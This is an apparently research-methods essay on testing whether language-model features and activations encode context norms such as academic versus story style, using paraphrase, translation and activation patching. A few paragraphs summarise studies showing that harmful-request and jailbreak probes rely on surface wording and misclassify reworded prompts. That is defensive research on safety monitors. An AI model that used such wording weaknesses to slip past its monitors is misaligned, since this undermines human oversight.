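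It is best to write two paraphrases of each request, one academic and one plain, that replace the same share of the cues. Any general effect of rewording should then be similar in both. With p = 0.9 and q values of 0.8 and 0.1, the distributed detector's retention should differ by 0.63 between them. A setting representation should activate almost equally on both.

The researcher has to measure p and q in the paraphrases themselves, because instructions to a paraphraser may not work as intended. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used Gemini to rewrite texts and tried to remove one SAE feature at a time. For a feature that responded to introductory phrases, the rewrites changed the target by 9% of what complete removal would require, while the other active features changed by 26% on average. For a feature that responded to punctuation, the figures were 1%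 and 22%.

### Predicting the activation from words

A researcher can also fit a regression that predicts the feature's activation from word counts:

predicted activation = b + Σ wᵢcᵢ

Here cᵢ is the number of times word i occurs, and the regression learns the weights wᵢ and the constant b from ordinary requests. The researcher applies the regression to reworded requests on new topics. Suppose it predicts a feature mean of 0.35 for plainly worded article requests. If the actual mean is 0.38, the words account for nearly all of it, but if the mean is 0.80, they leave 0.45 unexplained.

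That remainder may not be abstract, because the feature may respond to words that were absent from the regression's training prompts, and the regression can't assign weights to those words. A second regression on averaged word vectors would cover many synonyms of the training words, since these vectors give similar words similar values.

Published comparisons usually train a word-based classifier on the labels instead of the activations. How well this works depends on the property being detected. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98 on toxicity and jailbreak detection for a classifier using only words and word pairs. The classifier did worse on sentiment, where the meaning of a phrase like "not bad" depends on how the words combine. Noël found that word counts separated harmful from harmless instructions with an AUROC of 0.993. But in *Detecting High-Stakes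 Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a word-based classifier did significantly worse than a probe at recognising high-stakes conversations.

A probe that beats the word-based classifier may still depend partly on words. Choo and colleagues trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B that beat the word-based baselines on misleadingly worded requests. But it identified all three properties correctly for only 60.45% of those requests, compared with 94.02% of ordinary ones. The misleading requests may also have been harder in other ways.

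### Small edits that change the setting

A distributed detector can also fail in the opposite way, by hardly changing when a small edit changes the setting. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) proposed tests of this kind, in which experts make small edits that change an example's correct label. Adversarial examples do almost the reverse, since they change the model's decision but not the correct label.

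For context norms, the prompt could contain a page of academically worded notes and end with "Turn these notes into a research paper". The edited version replaces "research paper" with "short story". If the prompt had 20 equally weighted cues and the edit removed two, a distributed detector would keep 90% of its activation, whereas a representation of the setting should fall to its usual level for stories. A detector for the phrase "research paper" would also fall, so the edits need to indicate the setting in several ways, including word order.

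In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect harmful requests with over 98% accuracy on ordinary test data. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of the requests while keeping their grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still labelled most of these harmless requests as harmful, and their accuracy fell to between 8% and 37%.

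GPT-4o then reworded some of the harmless requests, and accuracy on them rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes had relied heavily on how people phrase harmful requests. They also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless requests that contained alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process". A simple classifier based on short word sequences had scored between 84% and 100% on the ordinary data, so the probes' high accuracy there was not good evidence that they had learned more than wording.

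Passing a set of small edits is also limited evidence. The 2020 paper notes that expert-written contrast sets give only an upper bound on how well a model's decisions match the correct ones near an example, because the experts may miss edits on which the model would fail.

### Features that are active on almost everything

Studies of SAE features often count how many of the features active on a text remain active on its paraphrase. By this measure, a feature active on every text has perfect retention, although it represents nothing about the text. The retention formula above is undefined for a constant feature, whose article and story levels are equal.

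In Huang and colleagues' results on GPT-2, features active on at least half of the activations remained active in 96% to nearly 100% of cases, while rare features, active on 0.5% to 5% of activations, did so in 59% to 65%. Ranking features by retention would therefore favour the least informative ones.

A comparison with unrelated text corrects for this. In a separate analysis, rare features remained active on 69.0% of true paraphrases, but they were also active on 45.2% of paraphrases of some other text. Only the difference, 23.8 points, is specific to the meaning. When Huang and colleagues trained the SAE to be more stable, the rates rose to 75.5% for true paraphrases and 50.7% for unrelated ones. The difference grew only to 24.8 points, so most of the apparent improvement came from features being active more often in general.

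*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes both errors in image classifiers, which can respond to irrelevant changes or ignore changes to what an image shows. For language models, *Invariant Features in Language Models* (2026) searches for directions that vary strongly when the meaning changes but weakly when only the wording does. A candidate feature's score could be the ratio of its change when the setting changes to its change when only the wording does. Changes of 0.70 and 0.07 give a ratio of 10. An almost constant feature that changes by 0.02 in both cases looks stable under paraphrase but has a ratio of 1.

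### What a failure can mean

A feature that stops activating when the prompt is reworded may be a cue detector, but the rewording may also have changed the setting or made the prompt unusual. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered true and false statements with typos, unusual word order and translation, then trained new probes on each version. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probes started with an AUROC of at least 0.96 on simple statements but did worse as the text became harder for the model to predict. A plainly worded request for a research paper may also be unusual, so researchers should compare it with other requests that are equally hard for the model to predict.

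A test that rewords prompts may also change the questions or topics. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports that the AUROC of an honesty direction fell from at least 0.9997 to between 0.52 and 0.59 on paraphrases of held-out questions. Replacing individual words produced almost the same score as restructuring the questions or translating them into another language and back, which suggests that the amount of rewording was not the main cause of the drop. Testing the same held-out questions in their original wording would show how much of the drop came from the questions.

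An SAE can also drop a feature when the underlying activation has barely changed. Huang and colleagues studied TopK SAEs, which allow only the k highest-scoring features to be active. Of the active features closest to the cutoff, 94.1% dropped out after paraphrasing, compared with 0.6% of those furthest from it. In one example with k set to 128, a sentence about a band's music was paraphrased, with "transcends language" becoming "surpasses language barriers". One feature fell from rank 128 to rank 155 and became inactive. Recording the feature's score before the cutoff would show whether the score dropped sharply or the feature only slipped below other features.

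The norm may also be spread across several features. Tian and colleagues found that features were active on an average of 92% to 94% of the new texts in SAEs with about 65,000 features, but only 85% to 87% in SAEs with a million. They note that a general feature for mathematics may fail to activate when a more specific one for algebra does. An SAE could likewise have separate features for medical and legal articles, each of which fails on some rewordings. Tian and colleagues also excluded features that often needed more than about ten tokens of context on either side, so their averages may be weak evidence about features that track the setting of a long prompt.

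To test whether the information is spread across several features, the researcher can train a linear probe on all the SAE features, using several wordings, and test it on a new one. If the probe succeeds where the single feature failed, other features carry information about the setting or its cues. Rewording changes the probe's score by exactly the sum of each feature's change multiplied by its weight, so the researcher can also see which features caused a drop. Mei and Ma did this for two probes that detected harmful prompts. For each prompt, they selected up to 20 features that changed strongly and consistently across rewordings. These accounted for 43% of the total size of all the features' contributions in one probe and 56% in the other. If the features that caused a drop in the score of a probe for the setting respond mostly to academic words, the probe was relying on cues.

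## Testing the feature in other languages

A translation replaces almost every word form, whereas a paraphrase can replace academic words with other academic words. If a translator replaces every cue, then p = 1, and the expected retention of a distributed cue detector, 1 − p(1 − q), equals q, the share of translated cues to which it still responds. A detector that responds only to English words should fail in Chinese because its q is near zero there, but one that responds to word meanings may have a q near 1 and pass.

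The researcher also has to translate the story requests, because a feature's usual level can differ between languages. Suppose a feature averages 0.90 on English article requests, 0.20 on English story requests and 0.60 on Chinese article requests. Its retention measured against the English story requests is (0.60 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20), or 0.57. But if the feature averages 0.55 on Chinese story requests, it hardly distinguishes articles from stories in Chinese, and its retention measured against the Chinese story requests is only (0.60 − 0.55)/(0.90 − 0.20), or 0.07.

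Translation keeps the topic, the layout and most of the punctuation, and related languages also share words, such as "hypothesis" and the French "hypothèse". Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) found in *When Meanings Meet* that a model translating from French to English often copied words with the same spelling in both languages, even when this was wrong, as with "coin", which is French for "corner". A language with a different script and few loanwords from English is therefore a better choice.

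### Word meanings that languages share

Meaning is the hardest thing for translation to remove, because models represent some meanings in much the same way in every language. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, showed this by patching activations between translation prompts in Llama 2 7B. For example, the donor prompt might ask for an Italian translation of the German word for "book", and the recipient prompt for a Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon". They copied the last token's activation from the donor to the recipient, one layer at a time. When they patched a layer up to 11, the model still answered "lemon" in Chinese. At layers 12 to 16 it answered "lemon" in Italian, and at later layers "book" in Italian. The output language therefore reached the last token at an earlier layer than the concept did.

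Dumas and colleagues then copied the activations at the word to be translated, from an early layer onwards, and the model gave "book" in Chinese. The model might still have translated between each pair of languages in a separate way, so they also averaged the activations for "book" over prompts in several languages. The average should have been a useless mixture if the concept were inseparable from its language, but it made the correct Chinese word more probable than a single donor prompt did.

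Körner and colleagues found that some of the apparent gains from this averaging came from the model choosing a different sense of a word. The French word "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado", and patching changed the model's answer from "avocado" to "attorney". Few other languages use one word for both, so averaging across languages favours the sense they share. This result is still consistent with concepts being shared across languages, but both studies used single words, mostly simple nouns, not whole texts.

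Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) extend the idea to sentences in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*. They propose that a model's middle layers place inputs with similar meanings close together, whether they are in English, Chinese or computer code. Across 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese sentences, translations had more similar activations than unrelated sentences, especially in the middle layers. The shared space also affects output. Adding the difference between the activations for the English words "Good" and "Bad" changed the sentiment of Spanish and Chinese text about as effectively as doing the same with the equivalent Spanish or Chinese words.

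Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, give the clearest example of a word meaning that passes a translation test. They calculated a direction for negation from 150 pairs of English sentences such as "We will not finish the chapter tonight" and "We will finish the chapter tonight". They added this direction to six models' activations while the models translated sentences from English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. This negated the translation in 48% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and language. Subtracting the direction removed a negation in 77% to 99% of cases, while random directions typically had no effect. The direction encodes roughly what "not" means, and it works in languages that express negation with different words. A feature for the meaning of "evidence" or "hypothesis" could transfer in the same way without representing any norm.

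Translating the same-words pairs, such as the story that quotes a paper and the paper that quotes a story, would reveal a feature that only detects word meanings, because both members of a pair contain the same word meanings in any language. Chinese is especially suitable because its nouns and verbs don't change form, so both members can consist of the same characters. It also puts "that quotes a paper" before "story", so a detector that had learned to use the first noun in English would give the wrong answer in Chinese.

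### Slang in English, Hebrew and Russian

The closest published test of style across languages concerns informal register. Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026), in *A Universal Vibe?*, collected about 8,600 uses of 163 words (130 English, 18 Hebrew and 15 Russian) that have both a literal and a slang sense. For example, "fire" is literal in a sentence about a big fire in London and slang in "That movie was straight fire". A feature that responded only to the word would respond the same way to both uses.

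The researchers recorded SAE features at these words in layers 9 and 20 of Gemma-2-9B-IT. They ranked all 131,072 features at each layer by

Δ = P(active | slang) − P(active | literal)

One of the most selective features, at layer 20, was active on 40.7% of slang tokens and 1.0% of literal ones in English, so its Δ was 39.7 percentage points. The rates were 43.0% and 1.0% in Russian but only 13.4% and 0.3% in Hebrew, so even this feature missed most of the slang in all three languages.

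Kialy and colleagues took the top 100 features in each language and counted how many appeared in all three lists. They found 9 at layer 9 and 10 at layer 20. When they shuffled the slang and literal labels 10,000 times, the average number of shared features was 0.74 and the maximum was 7, so the overlap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Most features were not shared. At layer 9, 32 appeared in exactly two lists and 209 in only one; at layer 20, 30 appeared in exactly two and 210 in only one.

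They then averaged the directions of the ten shared features at layer 20. While the model completed 20 sentence openings in nine languages, they added this average to its activations at six strengths. Negative strengths should make the text more formal and positive ones less formal. GPT-4o-mini scored each completion from 0 (very informal) to 1 (very formal). The table shows how these scores correlated with steering strength and, where the researchers checked, how closely they matched human ratings.

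| Language | Used to find the features | Steering strength and formality | Judge and human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Yes | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| Hebrew | Yes | −0.40 | 0.47 |
| Russian | Yes | −0.51 | 0.37 |
| German | No | −0.46 | 0.80 |
| Japanese | No | −0.51 | Not measured |
| Hindi | No | −0.43 | Not measured |
| Thai | No | −0.50 | Not measured |
| Georgian | No | −0.33 | Not measured |
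| Amharic | No | −0.44 | Not measured |

In the six languages not used to find the features, mean formality fell from 0.548 at the most formal setting to 0.245 at the most informal. In English and German, Kialy and colleagues also steered with five sets of ten random features, and the average correlations were close to zero. The effect is therefore specific to the selected features, at least in those two languages.

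The judge's overall correlation with human ratings was 0.62, but this came from 120 completions in four languages, and agreement was much weaker in Hebrew and Russian. For five of the six unseen languages, the only evidence that formality fell comes from GPT-4o-mini. Some of the fall in formality may also come from completions that switched language. About 10% switched, mostly to English, and more often when steered towards informal text.

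Another experiment appears to show that the features need not come from the language they affect. To steer English, for instance, the researchers used features that were in the top 20 for both Hebrew and Russian but not for English. At layer 20, the correlations across the three languages were between −0.72 and −0.77. But a feature outside the English top 20 can still be in the English top 100, so these sets may include some of the ten shared features.

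### What the slang features may detect

The slang and literal uses of a word differ in meaning and emotion as well as register. "Fire" means "excellent" as slang, and so do the equivalent words in the Hebrew and Russian lists. A feature for enthusiastic approval would therefore appear in all three top-100 lists and could be mistaken for a register feature. The shuffling test could not reveal this mistake, because approval also distinguishes the real slang uses from the real literal ones.

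Some of the results fit this explanation. Kialy and colleagues checked which words each feature's direction makes more probable. For the feature that was active on 40.7% of English slang, these words include "swag" and "dope", which are informal, but also "awesome" and "coolest", which express approval. Steering also changed the content of the completions. Given "In my opinion, the movie was", the model wrote measured prose when steered towards formality, but praised the film in all the examples of informal steering: "so good" in English, "a blast" in Russian and "really fun" in Hebrew.

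Random features don't control for this. A better comparison would be a direction for enthusiasm calculated from formal text, such as glowing and lukewarm letters of recommendation. If adding that direction lowered formality as much as the slang features did, there would be little reason to call the slang features register features.

The words around the slang are another possible cue. Attention heads can bring information from "movie" and "straight" to the position of "fire", so a detector that combines cues from several words could separate the slang use from the literal one. The researchers took most of the literal examples from the same collections as the slang, though, which reduces differences in general style.

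Kialy and colleagues describe the features as strongly associated with informal register, not as representing register independently of content. They argue that fully separating the two may not make sense, because people express register partly through what they say and how they feel about it. That is reasonable for register, but a norm also concerns when a style is appropriate. The experiments never varied whether the setting called for informal language, so the features could be detecting cues or switching style across many languages.

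### English as the hub

The switches to English also raise the possibility that a model might process other languages through representations close to English. A translated prompt would then partly repeat the English test. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) examined this in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* with the logit lens, which reads an intermediate activation as if it came from the last layer and finds the most probable word. When models wrote in other languages, the English equivalents of nouns and verbs often appeared first. For Mandarin, this happened with 41% of words in Aya-23-35B, which was trained on 23 languages, and 71% in Gemma-2-27B, a larger relative of the model Kialy and colleagues used.

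Schut and colleagues also steered models towards topics such as animals, and found that directions calculated from English text worked better than directions calculated from text in the language the model was writing in. If all languages shared the space equally, the source language should have made little difference. Wu and colleagues' sentiment directions showed no clear advantage for English, so the advantage may depend on the model and the property.

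The hub can be a language other than English. Wu and colleagues found that the middle layers of Baichuan-2, a mainly Chinese model, were closer to Chinese even when the input was English. BLOOM, whose training data were more balanced, had no clear hub language, although translations still had similar activations. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) cites similar evidence that models trained mainly on Japanese default to Japanese.

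A representation's closeness to English words is also weak evidence that the model is processing in English. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024) suggests that the model's concept space may just be biased towards English, without the model translating anything into English. For example, one of Kialy and colleagues' features promoted words such as "crazy" and "gonna", even though it distinguished slang from literal uses in Hebrew and Russian but not in English. The switches in language may also come from the output stage. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that removing the direction for the current language makes models revert to English, so a strong disturbance might have the same effect.

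It would help to repeat the translation test for context norms in a model like BLOOM. If a feature transfers between Chinese and Spanish in that model, it is less likely to be a detector for English academic words, but it could still be a detector for word meanings.

### The same setting with different conventions

A harder test uses languages in which the same setting has different norms. *Correlated metadiscourse and metacognition in writing research articles* counted 198 hedges per 10,000 words in English articles by British and American scholars, 166 in English articles by Chinese scholars, and 71 in articles written in Chinese. The purpose of hedging can differ too. *We may conclude that*, a study of article conclusions, found that English writers used more hedges to soften inferences and results, while Chinese writers mainly used them to show politeness and humility.

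A researcher could ask for the same article in English and Chinese. The model should hedge less in Chinese if it represents the norms, but about equally in both languages if the style comes from a detector of academic word meanings that works alike in both. The researcher must first confirm that Chinese articles in the chosen field do hedge less. In materials science abstracts, however, *A corpus-based comparison of stance markers in materials science research article abstracts* found that Chinese authors hedged slightly more than native English speakers.

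Models adjust some of these habits to the language. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, gave GPT-4o the same exam questions in five languages, with examples that expressed certainty and uncertainty equally often. In Japanese, 59% of the expressions of confidence in its answers were weak. Strong expressions made up 80% in Mandarin, 53% in German and 42% in English. This broadly matches how speakers of these languages write. But a model could produce the same pattern by learning which expressions are common in each language, without representing any norm for answering questions.

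It is therefore necessary to vary the norm within each language, using the earlier test that changes what a journal's reviewers expect. Suppose the model then uses these numbers of hedges per 10,000 words:

| Language | Reviewers rejected overconfident papers | Reviewers rejected overcautious papers |
|---|---|---|
| English | 190 | 90 |
| Chinese | 150 | 60 |

The effect of the reviewers is (190 + 150)/2 − (90 + 60)/2 = 95, and the effect of the language is (190 + 90)/2 − (150 + 60)/2 = 35. Habits tied to each language could explain the 35 but not the 95. A cue detector shouldn't produce the 95 either, if both descriptions of the reviewers contain the same number of academic words and hedges.

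If the candidate feature represents the norm, it should change with the reviewers' expectations in both languages. If it has the same high value in all four cells, it may represent the setting or detect academic meanings, and something else in the model must account for the change in hedging.

Politeness would allow similar tests outside research writing. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025) explains that cultures expect different levels of politeness and directness in the same kind of speech, such as a request. *Culturally-Aware Conversations* (2025) provides six situations, chosen with experts' help because the ideal response differs between cultures. But naming the culture in the prompt would add a new cue, since a model may associate "Japanese" with polite phrases whatever the situation. The prompt could instead show how people from that culture responded to earlier messages.

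## Copying setting information from one prompt to another

Rewording and translation show what a candidate feature responds to, and activation patching can test whether the model uses it to choose a style.

### The procedure and the recovery score

Take two requests from the two-by-two design: "Write part of a short story on how a lighthouse keeper watches the dark, knowing the boat is late", and the same sentence with "journal article" instead of "short story". Let the story request be the donor and the article request the recipient. The procedure, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe it in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, is then:

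1. Run the model on the donor and save its activations.
2. Choose a layer and a token position, such as layer 15 at the last token.
3. Run the model on the recipient, but replace the activation at that place with the donor's.
4. Let the later layers run as usual, and score the output.
5. Repeat for other layers and positions.

The score can compare a narrative opening with a hedged one, as in the cue-conflict test:

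log P(narrative opening) − log P(hedged opening)

Suppose that the score is −2 for the recipient, +3 for the donor and +1.5 for the patched run. The recovery is

R = (patched − recipient) / (donor − recipient) = (1.5 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.7

Copying the activation closed 70% of the gap between the two requests. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses the same formula to study how models count the letters in a word.

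The value of R depends on the score. If the two openings were the only possible ones, the narrative opening would have a probability of 0.12 in the recipient, 0.95 in the donor and 0.82 after the patch, and R calculated from these probabilities would be 0.84 instead of 0.70. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that different metrics and different ways of altering the prompt could lead to different conclusions about a model. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the difference in log-probabilities most. They point out that the same contribution from one part of a model can raise a probability by 1 or by 40 percentage points, depending on the starting probability.

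A patch that only damaged the model could still raise this score. If it made both openings equally likely, the score would move from −2 to 0 and R would be 0.4, although the patch had carried no information about stories. The researcher should therefore check that the narrative opening became more probable, not only that the hedged one became less probable. R is also unstable when the donor and recipient have similar scores, so it is safer to average the changes and the gaps over many pairs before dividing.

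### Scoring a whole passage

A style extends over many sentences, and a model might open like a story and then return to the style of an article. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, scored whole responses. For one of their tasks, three models answered questions such as "What is truth?" in verse and in prose. The researchers then copied the output of one attention head at a time from the verse run into the prose run, and calculated

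log P(verse response) − log P(prose response)

The model had written each response itself, and the score covers all of the response's tokens. The researchers used such scores to select heads for steering on this task and two others. When they steered only a few heads, this method consistently worked better than choosing heads by how well a probe could read the property from them.

The total log-probability of each paper or story should be divided by its number of tokens. If every token has a log-probability of −2, a story of 150 tokens totals −300 and a paper of 200 tokens totals −400, so the story appears far more probable only because it is shorter.

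The first sentence of a fixed passage also provides information about the passage's style. If the passage is a story, the model assigns higher probability to later sentences once the first is in its context, whatever the patch did. The researcher can therefore calculate R separately for the first sentence and for the rest.

The alternative is to let the patched model write freely. If the model uses 12 hedges per 1,000 words on the article request, 2 on the story request and 5 after the patch, R is (5 − 12)/(2 − 12), again 0.7. But a patch at the last token leaves the words "journal article" in the prompt, and attention heads can still attend to them while the model writes. The style may drift back toward that of an article, so it is useful to plot the hedges sentence by sentence.

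Responses should be scored on more than style. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues had a second language model rate the steered responses for the intended property, relevance to the question and fluency. Without the relevance rating, a patch that made the model tell an unrelated story would look like a success.

### Choosing the pair and the controls

Patching can only reveal information that differs between the two runs. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Copying activations from "The Louvre is in" finds the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, while copying from an Italian version of the original prompt finds those that deal with the language.

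The two lighthouse requests end with the same 13 words, so the model's activations at the last token can differ only because attention heads have brought information forward from "short story" or "journal article". If the patch transfers the style, the words near the patched position cannot be the reason.

The heads could still have carried forward only the identity of the word "story". The same-words pairs control for this. "Write a story that quotes a paper" and "Write a paper that quotes a story" can both continue with "The subject is a lighthouse keeper", and the researcher can patch at the end of that sentence. A distributed cue detector has the same value in both runs, so copying that value from one run to the other changes nothing.

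The output of a detector for the first noun would still differ between the two prompts. To rule out such a detector, the researcher can use a recipient from the other template, such as "Take a story and quote it in a paper", which names the story first, like the donor, but asks for a paper. Because the templates also differ in other words, the researcher should also copy from "Write a paper that quotes a story" into "Take a paper and quote it in a story". Both copies involve the same change of template, but the style should shift toward a story in the first and toward a paper in the second.

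Two controls show how much of an effect comes from something other than the setting. One donor has the recipient's setting and content but different wording. The other has the recipient's setting but different content, such as a beekeeper. Here are some imaginary results for an academically worded article request that scores −2, when the matching story request scores +3:

| Donor | Differs from the recipient in | Patched score | Change as a share of the gap of 5 |
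|---|---|---|---|
| Story about the lighthouse, academic wording | Setting | 1.5 | 0.70 |
| Article about the lighthouse, narrative wording | Wording | −1.5 | 0.10 |
| Article about a beekeeper, academic wording | Content | −1.8 | 0.04 |

The last column uses the same gap in every row because the control donors score about the same as the recipient, which would make R meaningless for them. A value of 0.60 in the second row would have meant that the patched activation mostly carried information about wording.

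Copying the activation from a story request about a beekeeper is a harder test. If the model then narrates the lighthouse keeper's night, the activation carries the setting separately from the topic. If the model starts a story about bees, the patch has transferred much of the request, including its topic.

The researcher should also swap donor and recipient, because the two directions can give different results. Suppose the model narrates only when two attention heads both signal a story. Copying one head's output from the story run into the article run does nothing, because the other head still signals an article, but copying one head's output from the article run into the story run stops the narration. If either head were enough by itself, only the first patch would have an effect. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point with AND and OR gates.

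### Layers, positions and decisions already made

A patch in the first layers at the words "short story" does little more than change the words of the prompt. The last layer's output at the last token fully determines the next token, so copying it gives an R of 1 for any pair of prompts. In between, a patched activation carries the results of every earlier layer. If the model has determined a narrative style by layer 25, a patch at layer 28 transfers that style, whether it came from a norm, a setting or a few words.

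Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *ParaScopes*, give an idea of how much one position can carry, and when. They saved the residual stream at a paragraph break, copied it into an otherwise blank prompt and let the model write. The resulting text had a cosine similarity of 0.43 to the paragraph the model had originally written, compared with 0.20 for text from a blank prompt without the copy and 0.82 for text from a prompt with the full context. The copy therefore recovered (0.43 − 0.20)/(0.82 − 0.20), or 37%, of the gap between the blank prompt and the full context.

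The result depended heavily on the position of the copied token. In a test with 20 pairs of topics, similarity to the second paragraph's topic averaged 0.12 for a token before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it, so copying from a few tokens too early would have shown almost no effect.

To compare layers, Pochinkov and colleagues used prompts whose second paragraph was about either kidney disease or monster trucks, and combined the lower layers of one run with the upper layers of the other. The first 25 of 42 layers had little effect on the topic, and layers 25 to 35 had the most. The effect jumped again at the output layer. They attribute this jump to a direct influence on the first word, so a similar late jump in R for style would be poor evidence that the model represents a norm. These experiments tested only topic, and style may depend on layers at a different depth.

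Donor prompts on which the model gets the style wrong could help separate the model's decision about style from the setting information behind it. Suppose the model answers the original lighthouse request with a cautious report instead of a narrative. The researcher copies an activation from that run into a neutral request to describe a lighthouse. If the model then narrates, the activation still carried the setting, and the academic wording determined the style later in the original run. If the model hedges, the activation may carry either the wrong decision or the academic wording that caused it.

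### Patching between two wordings of one statement

Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, used patching to find where in a model a change of wording affects the answer. They studied political stance rather than style. Four models with 4 to 14 billion parameters rated 239 policy statements, and up to six rewrites of each, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Two kinds of rewrite reversed the meaning. The other four kept the meaning but changed the construction, for example by making an active sentence passive or replacing "request" with "make a request for".

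A flip was a clear stance in the wrong direction, such as disagreeing with the passive version of a statement while agreeing with the original. The table gives the range of flip rates across the six kinds of rewrite.

| Model | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 3.5% | 27.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.0% | 14.3% |

These rates leave out every pair in which the model took no clear stance on at least one version. This excludes many pairs for Qwen3-14B, which took a clear stance on only 40% to 56% of statements, depending on the rewrite. In Gemma-3-4B, rewrites that kept the meaning typically moved the rating by 0.63 to 1.23 points. Differences between statements were larger (2.10 to 2.31 points), and random variation between repeated answers was smaller (0.24 to 0.42 points).

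The researchers then copied activations from the original statement into the reworded one, always at the last token of the prompt, and measured

R = 1 − d₁/d₀

Here d₀ is the distance between the model's ratings of the original and the rewrite, and d₁ is the distance after the patch. Both are Wasserstein distances, which measure how far probability has to move along the seven-point scale to turn one set of ratings into the other. If the patch reduces the distance from 1.0 to 0.3, R is 0.7.

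Patching the complete output of a middle-to-late layer restored the original ratings best. Patching only the attention output or only the MLP output restored them much less, and in the larger models it mostly moved the ratings towards neutral. The pattern was similar for rewrites that kept the meaning and rewrites that reversed it. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that both kinds of rewrite act through largely the same later mechanism.

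That conclusion needs care because a late activation at the last token already contains most of the answer, so copying it would restore the original rating whatever had caused the change. The researchers say they found places where a patch is sufficient to restore the rating, not the origin of the sensitivity to wording.

The same comparison would be useful for context norms if the researcher also patched earlier positions. Suppose a plainly worded request for an article produces a chatty article and an academically worded request does not. Copying activations from the academic request into the plain one, layer by layer and at several positions, would show where the wording begins to affect the style. If a candidate feature is far from those places, the wording probably affects the style without it.

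### Copying an arbitrary norm

In all these pairs, the norm changes only because the setting does, so a successful patch could have transferred either the norm or the setting. A better test would keep the setting the same and state a different norm in each prompt. The norms should be arbitrary, so that the model cannot have learned which words usually go with them.

Both prompts are for a report in the same journal, and both end with the same instruction to begin the report. The donor prompt lists a beekeeper aged 70 and her nephew aged 25, and includes the rule that this journal mentions people from youngest to oldest. The recipient prompt lists an apprentice aged 19 and a lighthouse keeper aged 61, and includes the rule that this journal mentions people from oldest to youngest. The two rules contain the same words in a different order.

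Without a patch, the model should mention the nephew first in the donor and the keeper first in the recipient. The researcher copies an activation from the end of the donor prompt into the same position in the recipient and looks at who comes first:

- The nephew: the patch copied the donor's answer.
- The keeper: the patch had no effect, or it copied a rule such as "start with the person listed second", which gives the right answer in the donor.
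- The apprentice: the copied activation carried the order of ages, and the model applied it to people who do not appear in the donor.

The score could be log P(apprentice) − log P(keeper). Ruling out other shortcuts would take many sets of people, with the ages and the order of the list varied. The researcher also has to check that the model follows each rule without any patching.

Even if the model mentions the apprentice first after the patch, it may not have tied the rule to the journal, because the activation might carry a general instruction to start with the youngest. To test this, the recipient prompt could then include a request for a private letter about the same people. If the model has tied the rule to the journal, the patch should change the order in the report but not in the letter. This requires the model to store a rule with a condition attached, which is harder to show than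 a transferred instruction.

A failed patch would be weaker evidence than a successful one, because the model may store the rule only at the sentence that states it, with attention heads copying it from there only when it is relevant. The researcher should also try patching the activations at the full stop after the rule, where both prompts have the same token.

The closest published experiment is Sankaranarayanan and colleagues' work on verse and prose, in which the donor prompts contain the instruction to respond in verse. But verse is a familiar style, and the two prompts differ in exactly that word, so a state that only detected the word "verse" would pass the test. The prompts also don't name a setting that the style belongs to.

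### Heads that affect the answer and heads that encode the relation

Patching can identify activations that affect the output, but these may not be the ones that stay the same across wordings. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) compared the two kinds of activation, using relations between words, such as antonyms, synonyms, and cause and effect, rather than context norms. The models had to infer the relation from examples in the prompt. For instance, after "hot → cold" and "big → small", the answer to "clean" is "dirty".

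The researchers tested four models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families on 1,050 prompts. The prompts covered seven relations, each in three formats (open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions in English), with 50 prompts for each combination of relation and format.

They ranked every attention head by causal effect and by invariance. To measure causal effect, they broke the relation in the examples, for instance by changing "hot → cold" to "house → cold", and copied in the head's average output from intact prompts. The score was the average rise in the probability of the right answer. To measure invariance, they calculated how similar the head's outputs were for every pair of prompts, and correlated this with whether the two prompts shared a relation, regardless of format. A head scores high on invariance if its outputs for "antonym" are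 similar in an English question and a multiple-choice one, and differ from its outputs for "synonym" in both.

In each of the four models, no head ranked in the top five on both measures. The two top-20 lists shared between 0 and 4 heads. The separation isn't complete, because the top-100 lists shared between 6 and 39. The overlap of 39 was in Qwen2.5-7B, which has 784 heads, so two random sets of 100 would have shared about 13.

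A function vector is the sum of the causal heads' outputs, and a concept vector is the sum of the invariant heads' outputs. For the same relation, function vectors from open questions were nearly at right angles to those from multiple-choice questions.

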